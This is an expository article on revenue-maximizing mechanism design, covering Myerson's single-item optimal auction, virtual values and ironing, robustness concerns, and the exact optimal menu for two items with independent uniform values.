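# Selling several items with and without a prior: Bayesian and prior-free approaches to multidimensional mechanism design

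## What the seller wants and what she knows

Mechanism design is a branch of economic theory about how to write the rules of a transaction when the participants know things that the rule-writer does not. Auctions and price tags are both mechanisms. Nisan (2014), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, dates the field from William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions and names its two main goals as efficiency (getting each item to whoever values it most) and revenue. A seller concerned with revenue wants the rules that bring in the most money, but she does not know what buyers would pay for her items. Asking them does not help much, because they will understate what they would pay if the price depends on their answer.

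Roger Myerson solved this problem for a single item in 1981. The problem is still largely open for several items, and Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *On Optimal Multidimensional Mechanism Design*, attribute the difference to what each buyer knows. Myerson's solution covers any sale in which a buyer places the same value on being served, whatever she receives. When she values items differently, a single number can't describe her values, and the problem becomes multidimensional.

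### The sale

The smallest version of the problem has one seller, one buyer and several items that are worth nothing to the seller if unsold. In *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (Hart and Nisan, 2012), the buyer has a value for each item, the most she would pay for it. The buyer knows these values but the seller does not. A buyer's *type* is everything she privately knows that matters to the sale. With one item it is a number, such as 0.8, and with two items it is a pair, such as (0.8, 0.3).

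An *additive* buyer values a set of items at the sum of her values for the items in it, so the buyer of type (0.8, 0.3) would pay up to 1.1 for both. Additivity is the natural starting point because her value for one item doesn't depend on which others she gets, though not every buyer is additive (someone choosing between two houses usually wants only one). The model also treats the buyer as risk neutral and measures everything in money. In Hart and Nisan's illustration, getting an item with probability 1/2 and paying 8 with probability 1/4 is worth 2 less than half the item's value.

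A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns buyers' reports into payments and an allocation of items. With one buyer, it consists of two functions, q and s. If the buyer reports type x, q(x) lists her probability of getting each item, and s(x) is what she pays. A truthful buyer of type x gains q(x) · x − s(x), where the dot means multiplying item by item and adding up.

Two conditions keep the rules realistic. A mechanism is *individually rational* if no buyer loses by taking part, that is, if this gain is never negative. A shop with price tags passes, since the buyer can walk out. A compulsory entry fee of 0.1 fails, because a buyer who values everything at zero loses 0.1. A mechanism is *incentive compatible*, or truthful, if no buyer gains by misreporting her type:

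q(x) · x − s(x) ≥ q(x′) · x − s(x′) for every true type x and every false report x′.

If the seller charges the buyer whatever value she reports, a buyer with value 0.8 will report a lower one, such as 0.1. A fixed price of 0.5 gives her no reason to lie, because her report determines only whether she buys at 0.5, and a truthful report means she buys only when the item is worth at least that much to her.

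With several buyers, the second condition has a stronger and a weaker version, because what is best for one buyer may depend on what the others do. In a *dominant-strategy* incentive compatible mechanism, each buyer does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. The standard example is Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2014) uses it too. A buyer's bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does, so she has no reason to bid below her value.

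*Bayesian* incentive compatibility requires only that telling the truth be best on average over the others' types, when the others are truthful too. Suppose two buyers have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the higher report wins and pays half of itself. If the other buyer is truthful, a buyer with value v who reports r wins with probability r, so her average gain is r(v − r/2). This is largest at r = v, so she tells the truth. But if her value were 0.8 and she could see that her rival had reported 0.1, she would do better to report 0.11, which would still win, and pay 0.055 instead of 0.40.

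### Why truthful mechanisms and menus are enough

Buyers in real sales rarely report their types. They bid, haggle or pick from a price list, and they do so strategically. The *revelation principle* lets a theorist study only mechanisms that ask buyers for their types and in which telling the truth is an equilibrium. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives the usual proof, by simulation. It starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium, meaning a strategy for each buyer that is best for her given the others' strategies. A second mechanism asks buyers for their types and plays their equilibrium strategies for them. If a buyer lies, the second mechanism plays another type's strategy for her. She could have played that strategy in the original mechanism and would not have gained by it, so telling the truth is an equilibrium of the second mechanism, with the same allocation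 and payments as the original.

This construction produces the auction in which the winner pays half her report. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, two buyers with uniform values each bid half their value in equilibrium. In the truthful version, they report their full values and the winner is charged half of hers.

That example also shows that the argument can fail, because the simulator has to know the equilibrium strategies, which depend on how the buyers' values are distributed. If the rival's value tended to be higher (the larger of two uniform draws, say), the same rule would tempt a buyer with value 0.6 to report 0.8. Hartline concludes that a seller who does not know the distribution cannot carry out the simulation, and may give something up by insisting on truthful rules. His example is eBay, which runs one fixed set of rules for every kind of item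 and lets individual sellers choose a price or an auction. A single rule that is truthful under every possible distribution must be truthful in dominant strategies. Some distributions put all the probability on one list of types, so reporting truthfully must be optimal for each buyer whatever the others' types are.

None of this is a problem when selling to one buyer, as long as the rules do not depend on data hidden from her, because her best move then depends only on the rules and her own values.

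With one buyer, every truthful mechanism is equivalent to a *menu*, a list of offers from which the buyer takes the one she likes best. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) states that a mechanism is truthful if and only if it can be represented this way. The menu for a truthful mechanism lists every combination of allocation and payment that some report can produce. Truthfulness means that each type likes her own offer at least as well as any other on the list. Conversely, a mechanism that gives each reported type her favourite offer from a menu is truthful, because lying cannot get her an offer she likes better. Adding an offer of no items at no charge makes the mechanism individually rational.

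In an example from Hart and Nisan, a buyer's value for each of two items is 0, 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability. The seller offers either item for 2 or both for 3. A buyer who is indifferent between options takes the more expensive one, which the seller can bring about at almost no cost. Of the nine equally likely types, (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) buy both items for 3, (2,0) and (0,2) buy one item for 2, and the other four buy nothing. Average revenue is 13/9, about 1.44, and Hart and Nisan report that no other mechanism earns as much.

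A menu may also contain a *lottery*, an offer that delivers an item with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For example, "item one with probability 1/2, for 0.2" gives a buyer who values the item at 0.8 an average gain of 0.2. For some distributions, the best menu with lotteries earns more than any menu without them.

With several buyers, each still chooses from a menu, but the prices on it depend on what the others report. In a second-price auction, for example, each buyer's menu is to get the item for the highest bid among the others, or to get nothing and pay nothing. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) sets out the general result for auctions of many items. Economists call it the taxation principle, and *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces it back at least to Peter Hammond's work in 1979.

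### The prior, and a running example

The menu view describes the form of the seller's choice but not which menu is best. With a single item, the best price equals the buyer's value, so it is 0.9 for a buyer who values the item at 0.9 and 0.3 for one who values it at 0.3. As Roughgarden notes, no single auction earns the most revenue for every list of values, and the standard solution is to use a *prior*, the probability distribution from which the seller believes buyers' types come. A *Bayesian* seller picks the mechanism with the highest expected revenue under the prior.

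For one buyer and a given prior, Hart and Nisan define three quantities. REV is the most revenue that any incentive compatible and individually rational mechanism can obtain. SREV is the most a seller can obtain by pricing each item separately, and BREV is the most she can obtain by selling all the items together at one price, as a *grand bundle*. SREV and BREV are easy to compute because each comes down to pricing a single thing, which is generally not true of REV.

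The running example has one additive buyer and two items, whose values are independent and uniform on [0,1]. One item offered at price p sells with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. The best price is 1/2, which earns 1/4 per item, so SREV, the revenue from selling the items separately, is 1/2. If the seller bundles the items, the buyer refuses a price p ≤ 1 only when the two values add up to less than p. These values form a triangle of area p²/2 in the unit square, so the bundle earns p(1 − p²/2) on average. The best price is √(2/3), or about 0.816. The bundle then sells with probability 2/3, so BREV is about 0.544.

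REV is therefore at least 0.544 and at most 1, the average total value of the two items, since no buyer pays more than her items are worth to her. Hart and Nisan, citing Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent, note that neither separate prices nor the bundle is optimal here, so REV is strictly greater than 0.544.

It is a little surprising that a bundle can earn more than separate sale when the items' values are independent, and it does not always do so. Hart and Nisan give an example of each outcome. If each value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, separate sale earns 2, while a bundle priced at 3 sells to three of the four equally likely buyer types and earns 2.25. If each value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, separate sale earns 1 and the best bundle earns only 0.75. Half of the buyers in the second case want exactly one item, and any single price for the pair either turns them away or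 undercharges the buyer who wants both.

### Wilson's objection

All these figures assume that the seller knows the prior. She might estimate it from past sales. Roughgarden treats earlier bids by comparable buyers for comparable items as a sample from the distribution, and gives the example of Yahoo!, where Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz used this approach to set reserve prices (minimum prices) in auctions for search advertising. A seller with a new product, or a single large asset, has no such data.

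Robert Wilson, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for work on auctions, raised a broader objection in 1987. His chapter *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* surveys research that applies game theory to detailed models of auctions and bargaining. Wilson thought such analysis was sound when it started from the trading rules, which everyone in a market really does know, but weak when it also assumed that details such as one trader's probability estimate of another's preferences were common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on). He expected the theory to approach reality only by repeatedly weakening such assumptions. Economists now call this view the Wilson doctrine, and usually take it as a call for selling rules that do not depend on such details.

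*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll 2018) describes an auction that shows how much a seller's revenue can depend on how buyers' values are related. There are two buyers and one item. With probability 1/2 both buyers have the same value, uniform on [0,1], and otherwise their values are independent and uniform. Each buyer knows only her own value. The higher report wins and pays the full amount reported. To take part, each buyer must also accept a side bet that pays her 1 if the two reports are identical and charges her 1 if they differ. The bet is fair for a truthful buyer. A buyer who reports less than her value is certain to lose the bet, and she loses more than she could save on the item. Both buyers therefore report truthfully, and the seller collects the winner's entire value.

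If one buyer believes that the chance of identical values is 40% instead of 50%, she expects to lose 0.2 on the bet. The item brings her no gain to offset this loss, so she stays away. Carroll adds that the economists who found such schemes, including Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, saw them as a warning about the models and never meant them for practical use.

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, made the complaint the premise of a research programme. They wrote that the literature "assumes too much common knowledge" and studied mechanisms that must work for a wider range of beliefs. The most common safeguard is to use dominant strategies, since a buyer who does best by telling the truth whatever the others do doesn't need beliefs about them. Carroll reports a 2007 result of Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely about a seller who has a prior over values but no idea what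 the buyers believe about each other. Under a regularity condition on that prior, she can guarantee herself no more than the best dominant-strategy auction earns. Without the condition, another mechanism can sometimes guarantee her more.

Even dominant strategies address only half of Wilson's concern. Buyers no longer need to know the distribution, but the seller may still need it to choose her prices. With only one buyer, the seller's own prior is the only problem.

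### The worst-case seller

A seller who distrusts her prior can instead consider a set of possible distributions, which may be very large, and choose the mechanism whose worst result across that set is best. Nisan describes the choice between these approaches as partly a difference between disciplines. Economists, like most scientists, model ignorance with a prior, while computer scientists tend to doubt that anyone can describe real distributions correctly and prefer worst-case analysis, which is more limited but more robust.

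A seller can measure the worst case in different ways. She can maximize the revenue she is guaranteed (max-min revenue). She can also compare her revenue with what a seller who knew the true distribution would earn, and either maximize the share she is guaranteed (max-min ratio) or minimize the largest possible shortfall in money (min-max regret). Hartline observes that these criteria generally select different mechanisms. Situations in which there is little to earn determine the guaranteed revenue, and situations in which there is a lot to lose determine the largest shortfall, while a guaranteed share protects the seller equally at every scale.

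Carroll suggests that the maximin criterion need not describe how anyone actually decides, which matters because such a pessimistic seller may seem implausible. The criterion can also be a precise way of saying that a simple rule is dependable. This may help explain why simple rules are common among people who never calculate a worst case.

The seller may also have partial knowledge. She may know the distribution of the buyer's value for each item but not how the values depend on one another, or she may have only a few past bids. In the running example, she knows everything except the buyer's type. Each later case changes the number of items, the number of buyers or what the seller knows.

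## One item and a known distribution: Myerson's optimal auction

*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) works out exactly which rules for selling one item earn the most on average, among all possible procedures. In its model, any number of buyers have independent values for the item, and everyone knows the distribution of each value. As before, buyers are risk neutral and an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller.

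### Which rules are truthful

The revelation principle let Myerson consider only mechanisms in which buyers report their values truthfully. If the other buyers tell the truth, a buyer who reports v gets the item with probability q(v) and makes an expected payment s(v), both averaged over the others' values. If v is her true value, her expected gain is U(v) = v·q(v) − s(v).

Now let her pretend to have a lower value, w. She gets what type w gets, and each time she wins, the item is worth v − w more to her than it would be to type w. Her gain from the lie is therefore U(w) + (v − w)q(w), and truthfulness requires U(v) to be at least this large. Type w must not want to pose as type v either, which gives a second inequality. Together they say that

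(v − w)q(w) ≤ U(v) − U(w) ≤ (v − w)q(v).

Comparing the two ends shows that q(w) ≤ q(v), so the chance of winning can never fall as the reported value rises. Letting w approach v shows that a buyer's gain grows at the rate q(v). Adding up this growth from the lowest type, here 0, gives

U(v) = U(0) + the area under q between 0 and v.

Since s(v) = v·q(v) − U(v), the seller's rule for who gets the item also determines each type's average payment, up to the constant U(0). She sets U(0) to zero, because a negative value would make the lowest type stay out and a positive one would reduce every type's payment. Myerson also proved the converse: if the chance of winning never falls as v rises and the payments follow this formula, the mechanism is truthful.

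With a single buyer and a price of 0.5, for example, q jumps from 0 to 1 at v = 0.5. The area under q up to v = 0.8 is 0.3, which is what a buyer with value 0.8 gains when she pays 0.5.

A less obvious example has two buyers with values uniform on [0,1]. If the higher value always wins, a buyer with value v wins with probability v, and her average gain and average payment are both v²/2. This holds both for the second-price auction and for the auction in which the winner pays half her report. Averaged over v, each buyer pays 1/6, so both auctions earn 1/3. This is an instance of *revenue equivalence*, a general theorem that follows from Myerson's formula. Any two mechanisms that allocate the item in the same way, and leave the lowest types with the same gain, earn the same expected revenue.

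### Virtual values

The seller now has to decide who should get the item. Suppose a single buyer has value 1 or 2 with equal probability. A price of 2 earns 1 on average. If the seller lowers the price to 1, she gains 1 when the buyer's value is 1 but loses 1 when it is 2. Selling to the buyer with value 1 therefore adds nothing to expected revenue.

The same thing happens with a continuous distribution. Let F(v) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most v, and f(v) the density at v. If the seller raises the chance of winning at v, every type above v gains by the formula for U, because the area under q has grown. The seller pays for this in lost revenue, usually called the buyers' *information rent*. Types above v have total probability 1 − F(v), so the loss for each unit of probability at v is (1 − F(v))/f(v). Subtracting it from the value gives the *virtual value*:

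φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The exact argument starts from the fact that a buyer's expected payment is the expected value she receives minus her expected gain. The expected value is the integral of v·q(v)f(v). The expected gain is the integral of (1 − F(v))q(v), because a chance of winning at v adds to her gain at every higher value. Subtracting gives the integral of φ(v)q(v)f(v), which is the buyer's virtual value averaged over the cases in which she wins. Brown University's *Myerson’s Optimal Auction Design* (2025), a set of lecture notes, goes through the integration line by line. Summing over buyers gives Myerson's central result that expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, counting zero when the item stays unsold.

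For each list of reported values, the seller can give the item to the buyer with the highest virtual value, or keep it if every virtual value is negative, and no other allocation can earn more. This allocation is truthful if φ(v) rises with v, since a higher report then never reduces a buyer's chance of winning. The winner pays the lowest value she could have reported and still won.

Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, showed that the virtual value is the *marginal revenue* of ordinary price theory. The quantity is the probability z of selling to a buyer. To sell with probability z, the seller must charge a price that a share z of types would accept, and the *revenue curve* plots z times that price. With values uniform on [0, 1], the price is 1 − z and the curve is z(1 − z). Marginal revenue is the slope of this curve, 1 − 2z. The buyer who only just accepts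 has value v = 1 − z, so the slope equals 2v − 1, her virtual value.

A distribution is *regular* if its virtual value never falls as the value rises. This is equivalent to having a concave revenue curve (Hartline 2013, *Optimal Mechanisms*). Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are all regular.

### Uniform values, with one buyer and with two

With one buyer whose value is uniform on [0,1], the virtual value 2v − 1 is negative below 1/2, so the seller should sell only when the value is at least 1/2. She does this by posting the price of 1/2 from the running example, which earns 1/4 in expectation. The item goes unsold half the time, even though the buyer would pay something for it. Myerson explains that if any positive report won the item, the buyer would report only a tiny value, and the seller would earn almost nothing.

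With two such buyers, the one with the higher value also has the higher virtual value. The best auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. Hartline works out its revenue by cases:

- With probability 1/4, both values are below 1/2 and the item stays unsold.
- With probability 1/2, exactly one value is above 1/2 and that buyer pays 1/2.
- With probability 1/4, both are above 1/2 and the winner pays the lower of them, which averages 2/3.

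Total expected revenue is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, or about 0.417, against 1/3 without a reserve. When both values are below 1/2, the seller loses a sale that would have brought her 1/6 on average, which lowers expected revenue by 1/24. When only one value is above 1/2, the reserve raises the average price from 1/4 to 1/2, which adds 1/8.

The best reserve stays at 1/2 however many buyers take part, although the item is less likely to go unsold when there are more of them. The reserve doesn't affect the price if the second-highest value is above it, and otherwise the seller faces the same choice as with a single buyer.

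Bulow and Roberts point out that the analysis depends on the seller being able to promise not to hold another auction if the item fails to sell, and on the winner being unable to resell it. The first assumption matters even with one buyer, who may refuse to pay 1/2 today if he expects the seller to drop her price tomorrow.

### Unequal buyers and irregular distributions

When buyers' distributions differ, the optimal auction is less familiar. In an example from Bulow and Roberts, buyer A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and buyer B's is uniform between 10 and 30. In an ordinary ascending auction, B always wins and pays 5 on average. A minimum bid of 10 raises expected revenue to 10, and a minimum bid of 15 raises it to 11.25.

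The virtual values are 2v − 10 for A and 2v − 30 for B. If A's value is 8 and B's is 17, A has the higher virtual value (6 against 4) and wins, although she values the item less than half as much as B does. She pays 7, the value at which her virtual value would be 4. The optimal auction's expected revenue is the average of the highest positive virtual value, about 12.08. Myerson describes this kind of rule as discrimination against buyers whose values could be very high, which discourages them from understating those values. The ban on resale matters most in such cases, since A would want to sell to B.

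Irregular distributions need a further step. Bulow and Roberts imagine 100 customers who each want one unit. Twenty have values spread evenly between 60 and 100, and eighty have values spread evenly between 20 and 60. Because customers are scarcer above 60, the virtual value drops from 50 to 20 at that point. The seller would like to serve a customer with value 59 ahead of one with value 61, but no truthful rule allows it.

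Suppose the seller has 20 units. A price of 60 sells them all and earns 1,200. She can earn more by offering a choice between a unit for certain at 65 and a 1/3 chance to buy one at 55. A customer with value 70 gains 5 on average from either offer, so the 15 customers with values above 70 pay 65, and the 15 with values between 55 and 70 enter the draw for the other five units. Revenue is 1,250.

On the revenue curve, selling 15 units at a single price earns 1,050 and selling 30 earns 1,650. At 20 units, the straight line between those points reaches 1,250 and the curve reaches 1,200, and this gap is the extra 50. *Ironing* replaces the revenue curve with the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it, which puts a straight line across every dip. The slope of the new curve is the *ironed* virtual value, which here is 40 for every value between 55 and 70. Myerson proved that using ironed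 virtual values in place of the original ones gives an optimal auction, whether or not the distributions are regular.

Buyers on the same straight stretch of the curve tie. The seller can break the tie at random, but Bulow and Roberts note that choosing alphabetically would earn her just as much.

### What else is true of the optimum

With a single buyer, ironing makes no difference and the seller needs no lottery, because any truthful rule for one buyer amounts to a price chosen at random, as Hartline explains. Suppose a menu offers the item with probability 1/2 for 0.2, or for certain at 0.6. A buyer prefers the lottery to nothing once her value reaches 0.4, and prefers the certain offer once it reaches 0.8. The seller could get the same result by tossing a coin to choose between posted prices of 0.4 and 0.8. With uniform values those prices earn 0.24 and 0.16, so the menu earns their average,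 0.20. For any distribution, the average revenue from several prices cannot exceed the revenue from the best one.

An upward shift in the buyer's distribution also never hurts the seller, because the buyer accepts the old price at least as often as before, so the best price earns at least as much. Hart and Reny (2015), in *Maximal revenue with multiple goods*, showed that this can fail with several items. Bulow and Roberts observe that even with one item, an upward shift in a buyer's distribution can hurt the buyer when others compete. It can reduce both her chance of winning and her expected gain, because the seller holds her to a tougher standard.

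Myerson looked for the best mechanism under Bayesian truthfulness and found one that is truthful in dominant strategies, so a seller who insists on dominant strategies loses no revenue. As in a second-price auction, the winner's price depends only on the other bidders' reports. Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, proved more generally that for every Bayesian mechanism in that setting, some dominant-strategy mechanism gives each type the same average chance of trade and the same average payment.

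*On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the idea with two buyers, each equally likely to be a low or a high type. If the types match, each buyer gets the item with probability 1/2, and if they differ, each gets it with probability 1/4. Averaged over her rival's type, a buyer wins with probability 3/8 whatever she reports, which Bayesian truthfulness allows. But against a low rival, reporting a high value cuts her chance from 1/2 to 1/4, which dominant-strategy truthfulness rules out. Changing all four probabilities to 3/8 keeps the averages the same and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Gershkov and colleagues extended the result to many other settings, including sales of several different items, provided that each buyer's type is a single number and the types are independent.

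Independence matters because correlated values let the seller use side bets, like the one in Carroll's example. In Myerson's example, two buyers each value the item at 10 or 100, and their values match two times in three. With side bets, the seller can earn 70 on average, which equals the expected value of the item to whichever buyer values it more. If she can never pay money to a buyer, she can earn at most 66⅔ on average.

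Finally, the optimum is easy to compute. Each buyer's virtual values depend only on her own distribution, so we can do a one-dimensional calculation for each buyer and then compare the results.

### Why a single number makes the difference

All of these properties can fail with two items. They hold here because the types lie on a line. Suppose the possible values are 1, 2 and 3. Type 3 could pose as type 2 or type 1, but the seller only needs to deter her from posing as type 2. If type 3 does not want to imitate type 2, her gain is at least U(2) + q(2). If type 2 does not want to imitate type 1, her gain is at least U(1) + q(1). Type 3 therefore gains at least U(1) + q(1) + q(2). Posing as type 1 would give her U(1) + 2q(1), which is no better as long as q(1) ≤ q(2). Gershkov and colleagues use the general result that, with finitely many types that are single numbers, a mechanism is truthful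 if the chance of winning never falls as the type rises and no type wants to imitate a neighbour.

To maximize revenue, a seller charges each type of buyer as much as she can without tempting that buyer to imitate the next lower type. Serving a buyer with value v then always lowers what she can charge the types with values above v. The seller can therefore calculate the resulting loss, (1 − F(v))/f(v), before she chooses the auction's rules.

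With two items, there may be no single next lower type. Neither (0.8, 0.3) nor (0.3, 0.8) is above the other, and a buyer of type (0.8, 0.8) might be tempted to imitate either. Which one tempts her more depends on the menu, so the seller cannot work out the cost of serving each type without already knowing the optimal menu.

Myerson's method can handle several items when one number describes each buyer. Hartline calls such sales *single-dimensional* and extends the method to cases where the seller can serve only certain groups of buyers together. In one of his examples, each buyer wants to send a message across a network that can't carry every message at once. The seller serves the feasible group with the highest total virtual value. With k identical items and buyers who want one each, this means selling to the buyers with the highest positive virtual values, up to k of them. If all values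 are uniform on [0,1], every winner pays the (k+1)th highest value or 1/2, whichever is larger.

The items may even differ. For example, an advertiser who values every click equally has a type that is a single number, although some advertising slots attract more clicks than others. The theory also allows for costs. If the seller values the item at 0.2 herself, she sells only when the virtual value is at least 0.2, and her price for a single uniform buyer rises to 0.6.

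Marginal revenue is also useful outside these settings. In *A Tale of Two Monopolies*, Chen and Gui (2025) analyze how a multi-item seller's revenue responds to small changes in the prices of sets of bundles. They use this to fully solve the two-item case when the distribution is symmetric and satisfies regularity conditions.

### What the seller has to know

Myerson's payment formula contains no densities, so a mistake about the distributions doesn't give buyers a reason to lie or stay out of the auction. It does reduce the seller's revenue, and Myerson warns that poor estimates of the distributions lead to a poor auction design.

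If the buyers' values have different distributions, the seller needs to know each distribution in full, as Roughgarden stresses, because she has to compare one buyer's virtual value with another's. If the values all come from the same regular distribution, she needs only the reserve price. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved that she can even drop the reserve without losing expected revenue if she can attract one more buyer.

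With one buyer, the seller only needs to know the best price, even if the distribution is irregular. Two sellers with quite different priors should post the same price if their revenue curves peak there. A small error in the price may not matter much. If the buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1], a seller who charges 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5 still earns an expected revenue of 0.24, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

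## Two items with independent uniform values: an exact solution and the methods it takes

Manelli and Vincent solved the simplest two-item version of Myerson's problem in 2006, 25 years after his paper. In this running example, the two values are independent and uniform, and the seller's optimal menu is either item for 2/3 or both for (4 − √2)/3, about 0.862.

### Who buys what

| Offer | Price | Types who take it | Share of types | Revenue |
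|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Both values below 0.667, total below 0.862 | 33.3% | 0 |
| Item one only | 0.667 | Item one at least 0.667, item two below 0.195 | 6.5% | 0.0434 |
| Item two only | 0.667 | Item two at least 0.667, item one below 0.195 | 6.5% | 0.0434 |
| Both items | 0.862 | Both values at least 0.195, total at least 0.862 | 53.6% | 0.4624 |

A buyer who already wants one item pays 0.195 more to add the other, which is the difference between the two prices. Total revenue is (12 + 2√2)/27, or about 0.549. That is 10% more than the 0.5 from pricing the items separately and just under 1% more than the 0.544 from selling only the bundle at its best price.

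A buyer with values (0.8, 0.3) buys only item one when each item costs 1/2. She buys both for 0.816 if the seller offers only the best bundle, and for 0.862 under the optimal menu. A buyer with values (0.75, 0.05) refuses the 0.816 bundle but buys item one for 0.667 under the optimal menu. But the optimal menu's higher bundle price loses the seller buyers such as (0.42, 0.42), who would have paid 0.816 for both items. *Robust Multidimensional Screening* (Deb, 2026) explains that the discount for taking both items attracts buyers with balanced values, while the single prices keep those who care about only one.

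Separate prices can't be optimal. Two prices of 1/2 amount to a price of 1 for the pair. Suppose the seller cuts the price of the pair by a small amount ε. A quarter of buyers already take both items and now pay ε less, which costs her ε/4. Some buyers who took only item one value item two at slightly less than 1/2, and they now add it. They are a share ε/2 of all buyers and each pays about 1/2 more, which brings in about ε/4. Buyers who took only item two bring in about another ε/4. A discount of 0.1 raises revenue from 0.5 to about 0.52.

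Preston McAfee, John McMillan and Michael Whinston showed in 1989 that such a discount is profitable for essentially any two items whose values are independent and continuously distributed. A small cut to an item's best separate price loses as much from existing buyers as it gains from new ones. The same cut to the price of the pair loses money only once, on buyers who already take both, but gains new sales of each item.

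The argument fails if an item's best price is the lowest value in its range, because every buyer already buys that item. *On Deterministic Optimal Mechanisms in a Two-Item Setting* (2026) identifies such cases where selling the items separately is exactly optimal. If item one's value is uniform on [0,1] and item two's is uniform on [3,4], the seller should charge 1/2 for item one and 3 for item two.

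### Why Myerson's steps fail

With one item, as Myerson showed, the right payments make a rule truthful whenever the chance of winning never falls as the value rises.

Suppose a seller with two items gives both to every buyer who values item one at 1/2 or more, and gives nothing to anyone else. No payments make this rule truthful, even though a higher value for an item never reduces a buyer's chance of getting it. Everyone who gets both items must pay the same price, since otherwise they would all report whichever type pays least. That price is at most 0.5, because a buyer of type (0.5, 0) will not pay more. But then a buyer of type (0.4, 1), who gets nothing if she is truthful, gains at least 0.9 by claiming to be (0.5, 0).

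Myerson's formula finds a buyer's gain by adding up her chances of winning along the line of types below her. With two items the types form a square, and many routes lead from one type to another. Under the rule above, a route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that raises the value of item one first gives a gain of 1.5, and a route that raises item two first gives 0.5. In a truthful mechanism every route must give the same gain. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias (2014), in *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions*, identify this requirement as the reason Myerson's approach does not carry over. The seller cannot choose the function that sets the chance of getting one item independently of the function for the other.

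In 1987, Jean-Charles Rochet gave the exact condition under which some payments make an allocation rule truthful, which economists call *cyclic monotonicity*. If each type in a closed chain takes the next type's allocation, the total value they receive must not rise. Payments cancel because the chain's total payment is the same before and after the switch. In the example, (0.4, 1) and (0.5, 0) together get a value of 0.5 if they are truthful and 1.4 if they swap, so the rule fails. On a line, the seller needs to check only pairs of types, but in a square she also has to check longer chains.

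The seller's problem is therefore still circular, because she needs to know the optimal menu to tell which lies she has to guard against. Under that menu, a buyer who takes only item one is tempted to understate her value for that item, and a buyer who takes both is tempted to understate either value.

### The buyer's gain as a convex function

A different starting point avoids this circle. Let u(x) be the gain of a truthful buyer of type x. In the running example, she takes whichever offer is best for her, so

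u(x) = the largest of 0, x₁ − 2/3, x₂ − 2/3 and x₁ + x₂ − 0.862.

Each offer is a plane over the square of types, and u equals the height of the highest plane at each point. This makes u *convex*, meaning that its surface curves upward or stays flat. The slope of u in the x₁ direction is the buyer's chance of getting item one, and the slope in the x₂ direction is her chance of getting item two. Where u equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.862, for example, both slopes are 1 and she gets both items.

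Rochet also proved the converse, that any nonnegative convex function u with slopes between 0 and 1 is the buyer's gain in some truthful and individually rational mechanism. The slopes give the allocation, and the payment is the value of that allocation minus u(x). Convexity ensures truthfulness, so the seller only has to find the best such u.

Her revenue from type x is x₁ times the first slope, plus x₂ times the second slope, minus u(x). To average this over the square, integrate by parts. For a fixed x₂,

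∫ x₁ (∂u/∂x₁) dx₁ = u(1, x₂) − ∫ u dx₁,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The same step for x₂ gives

revenue = ∫ u(1, x₂) dx₂ + ∫ u(x₁, 1) dx₁ − 3 ∫∫ u dx₁ dx₂.

Expected revenue is thus a weighted total of buyers' gains, with a weight of +1 spread along the right edge of the square, +1 along the top edge and −3 over the whole square. If each item is sold separately at a price of 1/2, the two edges contribute 5/8 each and the square contributes −3/4, for a total of 1/2, which is the correct expected revenue.

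The signs reflect how the seller earns money. A buyer at the top of the range gains more than lower types only because those types get items, which they pay for. Any gain left to types inside the square is partly money the seller could have kept.

### Finding the prices

The weights give a quick way to find the two prices. If the seller raises the price of one offer by a small ε, every buyer who takes that offer gets ε less utility, so revenue changes by −ε times the total weight of the region where buyers choose it. At the optimum, that total must be zero for every offer on the menu. Chen and Gui interpret this as the multi-item form of Bulow and Roberts's marginal revenue, with the seller changing prices instead of quantities.

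Buyers who take only item one, at price p, form a strip of width 1 − p along the lower part of the right edge. Per unit of height, the edge contributes +1 and the interior contributes −3(1 − p), so the two cancel when p = 2/3.

The weights over the whole square add up to −1. Every region where buyers purchase something has weight zero, so the region where they buy nothing must have weight −1 and therefore area 1/3. If the pair is priced at P, this region is a square of side 2/3 with a triangle cut from its upper right corner, and its area is 4/9 − (4/3 − P)²/2. Setting this equal to 1/3 gives P = (4 − √2)/3.

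This calculation assumes that the menu contains exactly these offers. Chen and Gui also show that no lottery belongs on it. Their argument adds a second condition, that a small price cut on an offer nobody buys must not raise revenue. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias knew of at least five ways to solve the two-item case.

### Proving that no menu earns more

To prove a mechanism optimal, we need an upper limit on what any mechanism could earn, and the weights provide one. In the easiest case, a single item with value uniform on [0,1], the same integration gives revenue as u(1) minus twice the integral of u. The weight of +1 at the top type can be matched with the weight of −2 per unit of value on the types between 1/2 and 1, which totals −1. Since u never rises faster than 1 per unit of value, u(1) − u(y) is at most 1 − y, which averages 1/4 over those types. The types below 1/2 also have negative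 weight, and u is never negative, so they cannot add to revenue. No mechanism can therefore earn more than 1/4, and a price of 1/2 earns exactly that.

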